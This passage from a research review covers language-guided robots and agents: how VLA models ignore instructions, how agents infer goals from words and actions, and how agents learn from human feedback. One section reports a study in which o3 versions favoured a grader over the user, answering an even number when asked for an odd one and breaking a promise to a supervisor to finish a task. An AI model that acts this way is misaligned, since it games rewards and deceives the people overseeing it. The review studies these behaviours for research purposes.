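Fei and colleagues suspected this explanation and tested it by leaving the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT's success at fetching objects hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot made nearly the same movements. When they removed the salad dressing, it grasped at the empty space.

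*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with blank instructions and with changed ones. The table's first two columns give success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. The last two show how often the gripper touched the newly named object, and how often it touched the object from the original task, after the instruction changed.

| Model | Normal instruction (%) | Blank instruction (%) | Touched new object (%) | Touched old object (%) |
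|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 4.7 | 83.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 28.8 | 63.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 30.8 | 65.6 |

π0 was no better than π0.5 at following a changed request, although the results with blank instructions would, on their own, suggest that it depends much more on language. π0 may have used the instruction mainly as a label for a memorised routine, as Yao and colleagues' text-adventure agent did.

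The models could sometimes find the right object, but the old target drew them away from it. When Fang and colleagues removed that target from one set of scenes, the models touched the newly named object in 64.4 per cent of trials on average, up from 39.0 per cent.

Learning to predict future video as well as actions does not prevent this failure. Two of the four policies Jiang and colleagues tested had learned to predict both, and they went for the newly named object in only 0.5 and 1.8 per cent of trials. A model can predict the video, like the actions, without using the words if the scene alone shows what the task is.

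### When a word refers to a place

A robot may also respond to a new word in the wrong way. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six VLAs by recording where the gripper first closed. When the request changed, three models still went to the location of the original task. π0, π0-FAST and, usually, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood during training. These models linked "butter" to a spot on the table, and the arm would go there even if someone had moved the butter.

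*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar link between a word and a movement. In a test where guessing would score 50 per cent, a version of GR00T chose correctly every time when instructions gave a position, but only 5 per cent of the time when they gave a colour. It had learned to move down when it received "red", wherever the red object was.

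π0.5, at least, contained the correct information. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the part of the network that processed its name shifted its attention to the bottle's new position. They then traced two routes by which an instruction could affect the arm. In one, the network combines the words with the image, and the part that produces actions uses the result. In the other, that part uses the words directly.

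With both routes intact, the robot reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. When the objects were in their usual places, the robot reached the target in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route. The direct route therefore hardly helped the robot when objects were in their usual places, and it reduced its success when they had been moved. Ordinary tests could not reveal this problem because they left the objects in their usual places, where both routes led the robot to the same spot.

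### Training in scenes where words are needed

LIBERO-Goal showed that robots need the instruction more when several tasks share one scene. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 75 tasks that share six starting scenes. On average, knowing the scene leaves 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 bits in LIBERO. They trained nine models on 3,750 demonstrations and scored whether each robot chose the right object, position or route, even if it then performed the movement badly.

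π0.5 averaged 92 per cent across four kinds of scene on the training arrangements, but only 15 per cent when the instruction was blank. Training on varied requests had therefore taught the robot to use its instructions. But its score fell to 56 per cent when objects swapped places, 38.5 per cent when familiar words appeared in new combinations, and 36 per cent when both changed, so it had not learned what the separate words meant.

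The models trained on only 50 demonstrations per task, so the results are weak evidence about what larger datasets could achieve. Guo and colleagues note that the developers of π0.7, a newer model in the same family, report that it follows instructions better with more varied data.

Instructions about how to do something are harder still. In one of RoboFollow's scenes, the robot has to carry an object past a certain point or leave it facing a certain way. When the test combined these requirements in new ways, none of the nine models completed more than 2 per cent of the tasks. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) also found that VLAs don't reliably follow instructions about how to act. The suspected cause is that robot datasets usually give one instruction for a whole episode. A robot trained on such datasets has never received an instruction that changes what it should do halfway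 through, as a correction does.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy strengthens the effect of the words while the robot is running. Fang and colleagues compute two movements, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_blank + ω(a_words − a_blank)

Suppose the arm would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 6 cm with "fetch the peach". If ω is 2, it moves 10 + 2 × (6 − 10) = 2 cm to the left. The best version of this method raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the newly named object from 30.8 to 46.3 per cent, and its success rate from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent.

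This can backfire if the word itself sends the arm to the wrong place, since exaggerating its effect also exaggerates the error. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the two routes separately. They measure each route's effect by blocking it, then amplify the one that passes through the image and subtract the direct one:

v_new = v + a·v_image − b·v_direct

Here v is the model's adjustment to its planned movement, and a and b set the size of each correction. In tests with moved objects, the method raised the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the target from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent, and the share of tasks it completed from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. The method needs no further training, but it can only use knowledge that the robot still has. After robot training, π0's attention no longer followed a moved object, and blocking either route did not help.

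Retraining has had mixed results. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its overall score on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent, but its score on reworded instructions only from 81.0 to 85.8 per cent. Guo and colleagues tried a stronger pretrained model, extra training on answering questions, guidance that amplifies the whole instruction, and LangForce, Lian and colleagues' training method. None of these changes closed the gap between trained and new situations. Separating the two routes produced the largest gain of all these methods, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues had first worked out what was going wrong.

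### A language model that directs a rescue team

The third design avoids part of this problem by keeping the language model outside the motor controller. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (Ravanbakhsh and Moradi, 2026) uses a language model to help direct two flying and two ground robots in a simulated disaster. The model converts an instruction such as "avoid the northern chemical spill" into a list of priorities and hazards. A learned high-level policy uses this list to choose strategies, such as scouting or searching for victims, and lower-level policies carry them out.

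Ravanbakhsh and Moradi compared this system with a similar one that received no language. With language, close to 90 per cent of subgoals matched the operator's intent, up from roughly 60, and the robots avoided hazards in over 70 per cent of episodes, up from about 55. The team changed its strategy after 70 to 72 per cent of updates during the mission, compared with around 50 per cent without language, and rescued 88 to 92 per cent of victims, compared with 65 to 70.

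The paper refers to "human operators" who give instructions during an episode, but it reports no participants, recruitment or procedure for collecting what they said. Each system trained for 40,000 episodes (20 runs of 2,000), far more than volunteers could plausibly have supervised. A program or a prepared list probably supplied most of the instructions, so the study is best treated as an experiment with scripted language.

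The baseline team couldn't receive updates, yet it was scored as responding to them about half the time, presumably because it often changed strategy for other reasons. The benefit of language is therefore closer to 20 percentage points than to 70. The system with language also had information that the baseline lacked, such as where the chemical spill was. To find out what understanding language added, the researchers would have had to give the baseline the same facts in coded form. The study shows that a language model can pass useful information to learned skills, but it provides little evidence about how well a rescue worker would work with the robots.

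### Understanding people without doing what they want

The robots in these experiments often failed because words did not affect their actions in the right way. A large language model tuned with reinforcement learning, as in GLAM but on a far larger scale, may instead correctly interpret what a person wants but do something else because it predicts that this will earn a higher score.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a version of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number but also received stray text about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model concluded in its written reasoning that it should give an even number, and it answered 4. To do this, it had to understand both the request and what the grader rewarded.

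A model that acts to please its grader is usually hard to distinguish from one that acts to help its user, because both behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about what graders and users preferred. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos in which graders preferred one programming style and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy used the style its documents said graders preferred in 80 per cent of its programs, and the second copy used that same style in 30 per cent, the 50-point gap would show that the model followed the grader's preference over the user's. They ran similar comparisons with OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer, and with a fictional European law.

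*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies its test for reward-seeking to four stages of one o3 training run that included no safety training. At later stages, the model sided more with the grader against users, developers and the law, while its preferences among those three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main programming tests and uncertain on the other two.

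The effect was largest in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish the job without it. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The late version had broken its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so most of the difference comes from the invented preference for honesty.

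As a check on their method, Højmark and colleagues trained another model to please users, but the test still showed it siding slightly with the grader on three of four tasks. They think the training had not fully worked. Changes over a training run are therefore more trustworthy than the size of any single gap. The results are also only indirect evidence about how a model treats the person it is talking to, because the "users" in the documents were programmers in general. The tested versions were not the o3 that OpenAI released.

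The finding still complicates the idea that text can supply meanings while reward supplies only the link to action, because reward can also teach a model to follow one party's wishes over another's. More varied training scenes would not necessarily help, since a model that correctly predicts what its grader wants can score well in all of them. A clearer instruction would not necessarily help either. "No, the other one" gives new information to a robot that has confused a peach with a pear, but the model that answered 4 had already correctly interpreted the user's request for an odd number.

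## Experiments that infer the speaker's goal from what was said

Someone who says "pass me a dish" probably wants a particular kind, and what they are doing at the time may show which. Some researchers therefore build agents that infer what a speaker wants by combining the utterance with other evidence. The agent's planner then pursues the inferred goal. This gives the agent less opportunity to work out what a person wants and then do something else, as the version of o3 did when asked for an odd number, but it can still infer the wrong goal. It also has to learn quickly, because it may get only a few sentences from one person. A reward model trained on people's comparisons often needs thousands of them, according to *Masked IRL* (2025).

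### Combining words and actions

The agent starts with a set of possible goals. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal g, given an utterance u and the person's actions a, is

P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) · P(u | g) · P(a | g)

P(g) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the person says or does anything. P(u | g) is how likely a person with that goal is to say those words, and P(a | g) is how likely they are to act that way. The symbol ∝ means that the agent divides each product by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1.

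Suppose a person who is slicing bread says, "Pass me a dish." The robot considers a plate and a bowl equally likely at first.

| | Plate | Bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the words | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the actions | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Based on the words alone, the bowl is twice as likely as the plate. Including the actions makes the plate twice as likely as the bowl, so the plate's probability is 2/3.

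The robot doesn't have to act on the most likely goal. Suppose it needs 4 seconds to fetch either dish and 9 more to go back for the other, but could carry both at once in 6. If it fetches only the plate, it has a ⅓ chance of having to go back, so the average time is 4 + ⅓ × 9 = 7 seconds, and it should bring both instead.

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that, for a given goal, what people say doesn't depend on what they are doing, but it often does. Someone already reaching towards the plates may say only "dish" because the rest is obvious, which makes the word weaker evidence for a bowl than the table suggests.

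### Feedback in people's own words

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of inference to whatever people chose to type. In their game, a learner steers a robot around a field of coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only a teacher can see the values, and after each eight-second round the teacher can send the learner any message.

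The researchers first had 104 pairs of people play ten rounds each. Teachers praised or criticised the learner in 63 per cent of rounds and described the shapes in 34 per cent. They said what the learner should have done in only 6 per cent, probably because describing good shapes is easier than describing a whole route. They tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

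The researchers then built artificial learners. Two of them score the tone of each message and work out which shapes it concerns. "Good job" concerns the shapes that the learner has just collected, "top left would have been better" concerns the shapes in that corner, and "yellow is bad" concerns yellow shapes. These learners assume that

tone ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

where each f is one kind of shape's share of what the message is about, and each w is what that kind is worth. Suppose the learner collects three pink squares and one blue circle, and the teacher's praise scores 6. If earlier messages suggest that blue circles are worth −6, pink squares should be worth about 10, since 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−6) = 6. The learner keeps a probability distribution over these values and updates it after every message.

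The "literal" learner does only this. The "pragmatic" learner also treats a message with no detectable tone, such as "pink circles", as a recommendation, and assumes that shapes the teacher doesn't mention matter less. A third learner is a neural network trained on the human games.

Another 148 people each taught one of these learners live. The pragmatic learner earned 42.8 per cent of the highest possible score, the network 35.0 and the literal learner 34.7. Human learners had earned 44.3 per cent. Unlike the artificial learners, they could see their scores, but some ignored their teachers, so the human figure is not a demanding standard.

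The study also compared live teaching with recorded messages from the human games. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but the learners improved faster from round to round with a live teacher, who could respond to what they had just done.

### Instructions, descriptions and later choices

How far an agent should generalise from an utterance depends on why the person said it. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues tested their prediction that speakers switch from instructions to descriptions as the listener faces more choices. They asked people to advise imaginary tourists on picking mushrooms. Each tourist would visit one patch that the adviser could see and zero, one or three that nobody had seen yet. After excluding people who failed comprehension or attention checks, the researchers had 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 of their 119 participants.

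People favoured instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch and descriptions when there were more patches to come. The form of the advice therefore reveals how far ahead the speaker is thinking. Sumers and colleagues built a learner that uses this clue to infer the speaker's horizon H, the number of choices the advice is meant to cover, together with the mushroom values w:

P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ P(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

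The sum runs over possible horizons, and s is the visible patch. An instruction makes a short horizon more likely, so the learner draws weaker conclusions about other patches.

This learner earned an average of 0.94 per choice in new patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took the advice literally. Two learners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91. The advice also reduced losses during trial and error. Over 25 choices, an agent with no advice earned 12.14 points less than it would have by always choosing the best mushroom, while one that started from the inferred values fell short by 9.55. But people chose their advice from menus, so the study tested how they choose between instructions and descriptions, not whether an agent could understand advice in their own words.

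Ordinary requests often do both jobs. Someone who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" picks out one flight and also suggests that the airline matters to them. If that flight happens to be expensive, an agent that looks only at the choice might conclude that the person likes expensive flights. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, combined the two readings:

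P(u | θ) = α · P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

Here θ stands for the person's preferences. The first term is the probability of the words if the speaker is trying to get the right flight booked now, and the second is the probability of the same words if the speaker is describing their general preferences. The researchers set α to 0.5, so the two terms have equal weight.

The researchers collected 2,568 utterances in 813 games between pairs of people. One player received made-up preferences over eight features of flights, and the other had to book flights for the first player. The researchers then replayed 91 games to the model and tested whether the preferences it inferred correctly identified the best of three new flights. Guessing would score 33 per cent.

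| Evidence used | Best new flight chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| The flight the words pick out | 52.8 |
| The preferences the words describe | 57.8 |
| Both | 59.1 |

Most of the improvement over treating requests as instructions came from reading them as descriptions of the speaker's preferences. The choice of flight became more useful as a game went on, because people kept mentioning their strongest preferences while each new choice revealed something about the others. The test set consisted of the highest-scoring games, where the players had communicated best, so the model might do worse with less articulate customers.

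### Requests that belong to a plan

The meaning of a request for help often depends on a plan with many steps, unlike a flight booking, which takes one choice. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant built for such requests. One of its test worlds has three red keys and four gems, some behind locked doors. A person who wants one of the gems starts walking and asks, "Can you pass me the red key?"

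For each gem, CLIPS works out how the person and the assistant could reach it together. It assumes that people usually choose efficient steps but sometimes make mistakes:

P(step) ∝ exp(−β · cost)

The cost is the estimated total cost of reaching the gem after taking that step, and β sets how reliably the person chooses low-cost steps. With β at 1, a step with a cost of 5 is about seven times as likely as one with a cost of 7. CLIPS compares these predictions with the person's movements. It then lists requests that would fit each plan, and a language model estimates how likely a person making each request would be to use the words CLIPS received. CLIPS then chooses the help with the lowest expected cost.

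Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed CLIPS to update its beliefs from the person's actions but not from its own. If it treated its own inaction as part of the joint plan, it could infer that the person must want a gem that requires no help.

The researchers wrote 30 problems with gems and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated household. They showed the gem problems to 100 people, who judged which gem the person in each problem wanted and how the assistant should help.

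| Method | Probability given to the true goal, gems | Probability given to the true goal, household | Plan length relative to CLIPS, gems | Plan length relative to CLIPS, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| Human judges | 0.67 | – | – | – |

CLIPS could also go beyond the literal request. When a person asked for one red key but needed two, it fetched both. When a person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both gems the person might want.

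This is strong evidence that words and actions are more informative together, but weaker evidence that CLIPS would be a good partner. The human judges never worked with it, and the person it helped was simulated by a program that planned jointly with the assistant, much as CLIPS assumes people do.

Inferring a person's goal can also help a robot make out what they said. *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the speaker's likely goal and plan to interpret speech distorted by background noise, accents or mispronunciation. In simulated homes, the system followed spoken instructions better than leading speech and language models.

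### Goals missing from the list

CLIPS considers every possible goal, which is easy with four gems. In a real kitchen, the list will be incomplete, and applying Bayes' rule won't reveal what is missing. Suppose the person slicing bread is making bread pudding and wants a baking dish. If their words have a likelihood of 0.6 under that goal and their actions 0.8, and all three goals have equal priors, the baking dish has a probability of 0.57 and the plate 0.29. A robot that considered only the other two goals would give the plate 0.67.

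Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that checking every goal becomes impractical as the number of goals grows. They suggest focusing on likely goals and using language models to propose interpretations. Several later systems use language models in a similar way. *AutoToM* (2025) uses one both to suggest what a person might want or believe and to estimate the probabilities in Bayes' rule. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses one to generate possible goals and actions, then weighs them with Bayesian inference.

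In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) add that people often form their goals as they talk. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", then settle on a vanilla cake for 12, and later rule out dairy. Their system, GOOD, keeps a list of goals in plain English, and a language model adds and removes goals during the conversation. In one version, the model also compares goals in pairs to decide which are most likely.

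A side experiment with 30 multiple-choice questions shows that better inference helps only when the right goal is among the candidates. When the right answer was certain to be included, comparing candidates in pairs found it every time, while simpler prompts found it 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, comparing pairs found the right answer 33 per cent of the time, about the same as the other methods. In the main tests, GOOD matched or beat agents without a list of goals, but language models played the users and did most of the scoring.

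Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combined an open list with observed actions and clarifying questions. Their system, BALI, helps someone cook. A language model suggests dishes that fit what the person has said and done. BALI asks a question when

H > C · log n

where H is the entropy of its beliefs, a measure of its uncertainty, n is the number of possible dishes and C is the cost of interrupting. C is highest just after a question and then falls, which discourages pestering. In the example of the plate and the bowl, H is 0.92 bits and log₂ 2 is 1, so the robot would ask if C were below 0.92. It prefers questions whose answers would rule out the most possibilities.

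Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulations in which a program cooked one of 30 recipes that BALI had not been told about.

| Method | Unneeded steps per meal | Right dish ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GOOD, words only | 13.4 | 56.7 |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8 |
| BALI, no questions | 4.9 | 57.5 |
| BALI, with questions | 4.1 | 75.2 |
| BALI, with questions and a larger language model | 3.1 | 78.9 |

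When it could not ask questions, BALI identified the dish hardly more often than GOOD but wasted far fewer steps. Unlike GOOD, it also planned ahead, and a sensible next step can suit several dishes. Asking about two questions per meal greatly improved its guesses. A complete list was still better where one existed. When BALI could ask questions and had all 30 recipes, with many examples of how to cook each, it wasted no steps.

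The researchers also tried BALI on a real robot with three people from their research group. One asked for "something healthy" and began fetching vegetables. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and the answer pointed to a salad. But the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step, which is slow for someone who is cooking. BALI also assumes that the person and the robot take turns and that the person never changes their mind about the dish.

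### People who don't fit the model

Even with a complete list, the agent can be wrong about how people speak and act. Suppose people slice bread just as often when they want a bowl, perhaps for soup, as when they want a plate. Slicing bread should then have the same probability under either goal, which makes the bowl twice as likely as the plate. The robot ranked the plate above the bowl because its model of people's behaviour was wrong.

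In the mushroom study, Sumers and colleagues found such a mistake in their own model. It predicted that speakers would exaggerate when this led to better choices, for instance by saying that spots were worth 2 when they were worth 1, but people often chose the true statement instead. To address the wider problem, the researchers leave some of the speaker's habits uncertain and infer them too. Their learner that inferred the horizon scored 0.94, slightly better than the 0.93 of a learner given the true horizon, apparently because people did not always choose advice that suited the true horizon. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly allow for different values of β, so CLIPS doesn't have to assume that everyone plans equally well. This protects an agent only against the kinds of variation that its designers anticipated.

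Another reply is that a language model may have learned enough about people to work without a hand-built model of the speaker. In 2024, GPT-4V did little better than chance at identifying the gem. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3-27B on 20 problems in a similar world, including some with incomplete or ambiguous requests. With seven worked examples of the reasoning in their prompts, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as 52 people who played the assistant. Explicit Bayesian inference may therefore be unnecessary for small puzzles. But a program again played the person who needed help, and CLIPS had chosen the right help more often than the average human judge.

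Smaller language models, at least, may need special training to draw such inferences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Gemma-2 9B could infer a traveller's preferences from the flights they chose. Without extra training, the model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant barely more often than chance. A version trained on the travellers' true choices agreed 69 per cent of the time, and one trained to copy the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed 84 per cent of the time. The second version's uncertainty also tracked the ideal assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30, which would matter for an agent that has to decide when to ask a question. The model learned about travellers from their choices rather than their words, so the study doesn't show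 that the same training would help a model interpret what people say.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to predict human behaviour in an experiment with human participants. A person and a robot arm, who could talk to each other, built a structure from coloured pieces. Each could see only their own two-dimensional picture of how it should look. For each picture the person might have, the language model predicted what the person would do, compared this with what they had done and updated the robot's beliefs about which picture they had.

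Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. They needed an average of 5.2 steps with the robot that inferred goals and 6.4 with an otherwise identical robot that didn't. Their average trust scores afterwards were 84.9 and 81.1, respectively. Four of the five students gave up in frustration on the third robot, which was trained by reinforcement learning in self-play. In simulation, two such agents had finished every game in five steps, but all ten games that paired one with a language-model agent failed. These results are consistent with the problem of private conventions in Say-Select, although this robot also had no access to what people said.

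Only the comparison between the two robots that could talk is relevant to goal inference, and a difference of 1.2 steps among five people could easily be chance. The games were also so short that the robot updated its beliefs only twice in each.

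## Agents trained and judged by people who give them instructions

Programmers cannot write a test of success for most of what people say, so some researchers train agents on people's judgments instead. People give instructions in their own words, watch what the agent does, and react. Their reactions can replace a programmed reward, and their judgments can show whether the agent is useful to them. Most of these agents learn to follow instructions without learning to ask the instructor questions.

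### Five steps in the Playhouse

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained an agent in the Playhouse, a simulated house with furniture and toys. Two players, a setter and a solver, share the house for five minutes. The setter gives instructions or asks questions, and the solver carries them out or answers. Setters make up their own requests or work from a loose prompt, such as "Ask the other player to hand you something".

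The team first trained an agent to imitate the solvers in recorded sessions between two people. People then acted as setters for this agent. In some sessions, a second person watched and took over the controls when the agent was failing, which produced examples of how to recover from a mistake.

In the third step, raters watched recordings from the solver's viewpoint and marked the moments when it made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf, they gave a positive mark when the solver picked up the duck and a negative mark when it picked up anything else. The raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

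The fourth step turned these marks into a reward model. Researchers often ask people which of two attempts they prefer, but two Playhouse sessions may have different rooms, requests and conversations, which makes them hard to compare. The team therefore compared moments within one session. The reward model assigns a utility U to everything the solver has seen and heard up to a given moment. If a rater made only positive marks between two moments, the later moment counts as preferred. If the marks were all negative, the earlier one does. Training minimises

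L = −ln σ(U_preferred − U_other)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the difference into a probability. If the preferred moment has a utility of 0.7 and the other 0.2, the loss is 0.47. With the utilities the wrong way round it is 0.97, so training pushes the preferred moment's utility above the other's. Where there are no marks between two moments, a separate term pulls their utilities together.

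A reward model trained like this could learn to recognise competent movement without using the instruction. To prevent that, the team created artificial failures for about a third of the episodes. They replaced the instruction with one from another session, or the solver's reply with an unrelated one, and trained the model to score the result as a mistake. Jiang and colleagues used the same manipulation to test robots.

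Finally, the agent learned by reinforcement learning, with the change in utility as its reward:

rₜ = Uₜ₊₁ − Uₜ

Suppose the utility goes from 0.2 to 0.7 when the agent picks up the duck, then falls to 0.4 when it drops the duck in the wrong room. The agent's rewards are +0.5 and then −0.3. The team kept training the agent on the imitation objective alongside this reward.

### Human judgments and scripted rewards

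People then played five-minute sessions with the finished agent and judged whether it had done what they wanted. It succeeded 89 per cent of the time, which is about 93 per cent of the success rate of humans in the same role. It also succeeded significantly more often than the agent trained by imitation alone, and finished sooner.

As a control, the team trained another agent by imitation and then reinforcement learning, but with programmed rewards for six scripted tasks, such as putting one object next to another or naming a colour. This agent did well on those tasks. The team then tested the agents on 162 scenarios from sessions in which people had tried to think of requests that would be hard for an agent, such as building a tower from the white objects in the living room. Each agent continued each scenario ten times, and people judged the recordings. The agent trained with programmed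 rewards did poorly. The agent trained on human judgments did significantly better than the imitation-only agents, including one with more than twice as many parameters.

Both agents trained with rewards had started by imitating people, so the one that failed had already been trained on a great deal of human language. Further training on scripted rewards still didn't prepare it for what people asked. Hill and colleagues had found a similar gap between commands generated from templates and commands typed by people. Given these two results, a high score on scripted tasks should count as very weak evidence of how well an agent will work with people.

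The control is weaker evidence about the reward itself, because the two agents differed in both their tasks and their rewards. One practised a wide range of human requests and learned from human judgments, while the other practised six kinds of scripted request and learned from a programmed reward. An agent that practised only the scripted requests might have failed even with the learned reward model. A designer can ignore this distinction, since nobody knows how to program rewards for the wider range of requests, but it matters to the dispute over whether reward is enough.

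The team also repeated the cycle for one type of request, building towers. They collected 55,000 sessions with the imitation agent, trained a better agent, and collected another 66,000 sessions with it. After the second round, the agent scored higher than human solvers on tower-building tests. The gains from reinforcement learning were generally larger for moving things than for answering questions.

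The team acknowledge that raters who mark moments may find it easier to judge what has just happened than what it will lead to, and that the agent may then avoid a necessary step because it looks like a mistake. For example, SHRDLU had to move a green block before it could pick up the red one underneath. A Playhouse rater who saw a solver reach for the green block might well have marked it negatively.

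### A recorded instructor can't answer

The agent needed more practice than people could supervise, so the team recreated the starting layout of a recorded session and replayed everything the setter had said and done, while the new agent acted freely. This works for a request that stands on its own, but the agent cannot learn from back-and-forth conversation this way.

Suppose the recorded setter says "Put the ball in the box" and there are two balls. The agent asks, "The white or the red one?" The team had told raters to mark relevant questions like this as positive, so the reward model may reward the agent for asking. But the recording contains an answer only if the original solver asked the same thing. Otherwise the setter carries on without answering, and the agent never gets the benefit of an answer.

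Recorded corrections can also cause errors because they respond to the original solver's mistakes. If the new agent has already picked the right ball, obeying a recorded "no, the other one" makes it fail.

The team also replaced the recording with a second network trained to imitate human setters. Agents that practised with this simulated setter did as well as the others in live sessions and on easier test scenarios, but worse on difficult ones. Unlike a recording, a simulated setter can respond to what the agent does, but the agent can learn only as much about conversation as the simulation reproduces.

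### Learning from a partner's button presses

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) trained an agent using feedback from the people instructing it. The agent played CerealBar, a game in which two players move around a 3D world, collect sets of matching cards and share the score. A human leader plans, collects some of the cards and types instructions. The agent is the follower and can move forward or backward, turn left or right, and stop. While it moves, the leader can press a button to rate its behavior as good or bad, or reboot it if it goes badly astray.

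The agent first learned from 8,790 instructions in games between two people. It then played with people in rounds, retraining each time on everything collected so far. To convert presses into rewards, the program first moves each press back 0.2 seconds to allow for human reaction time. It then adds up the presses between one action and the next, counting +1 for good and −1 for bad, and uses the sign of the total as the reward. An action with no press takes the reward of the next action that has one, up to eight actions later, because a leader may need several steps to see where the follower is heading. This raised the share of actions with a reward from 63 to 82 per cent.

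The learning rule treats each action as a separate decision and ignores later rewards, an approach called a *contextual bandit*. For instruction u and observation o, the network's weights change by

Δθ ∝ c · r · ∇ log π(a | u, o)

where c is the smaller of 1 and the action's present probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. Suppose a leader objected to a left turn that had a probability of 0.5, and retraining has since reduced this to 0.1. Then c is 0.2, and the old objection has a fifth of its original weight. Without this factor, training could go on suppressing an action that the agent had almost stopped taking.

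Over 11 rounds, Suhr and Artzi collected 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions for about $16,000, or 34 cents per instruction.

| Measure | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions carried out correctly (%) | 66.7 | 82.1 |
| Points per game | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Actions with positive feedback (%) | 44.9 | 60.3 |
| Actions with negative feedback (%) | 10.1 | 4.7 |
| Instructions that ended in a reboot (%) | 15.2 | 8.7 |
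| Games where the leader agreed that the follower had completed every task (%) | 27.7 | 59.8 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points per round, with progress levelling off after the sixth. To measure how much of this came from people getting better at using the agent, Suhr and Artzi deployed the first and last agents side by side, without telling players which one they had. The unchanged first agent did better than it had originally, carrying out 70.4 per cent of instructions correctly, while the last carried out 83.6 per cent. People's adaptation therefore explains roughly a fifth of the improvement. Few studies of learning from people include this check, and without it the researchers would have attributed the whole improvement to the agent's learning.

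A shorter experiment compared versions of the method over five rounds. Feedback taught the agent about as much as recordings of human followers from the same number of games. An agent that started with a quarter of the usual recordings improved from 35 to 64 per cent, but players rated only 2 per cent of its first-round games positively. A designer who relies on users to teach a weak agent therefore needs users who will tolerate its poor performance.

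The follower in CerealBar can't speak, and it responds to each instruction without any record of earlier ones, so a correction like "No, the other one" would be almost useless to it. The leader's objections can improve the agent in the next round of training, but the leader has to give a new, complete instruction to correct a mistake in the current game.

### Learning from what people say next

Later work from Artzi's group did not use the buttons. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) noted in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* that people who get a poor response usually show it in their next message, by objecting, rephrasing or starting again. In their game, a person and a model see the same ten tangrams, abstract figures made from puzzle pieces, and the person has to get the model to select three to five of them. The same tangram might look like a bat to one person and a lowercase "w"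 to another. The model receives the conversation so far, so it may understand references such as "the other one".

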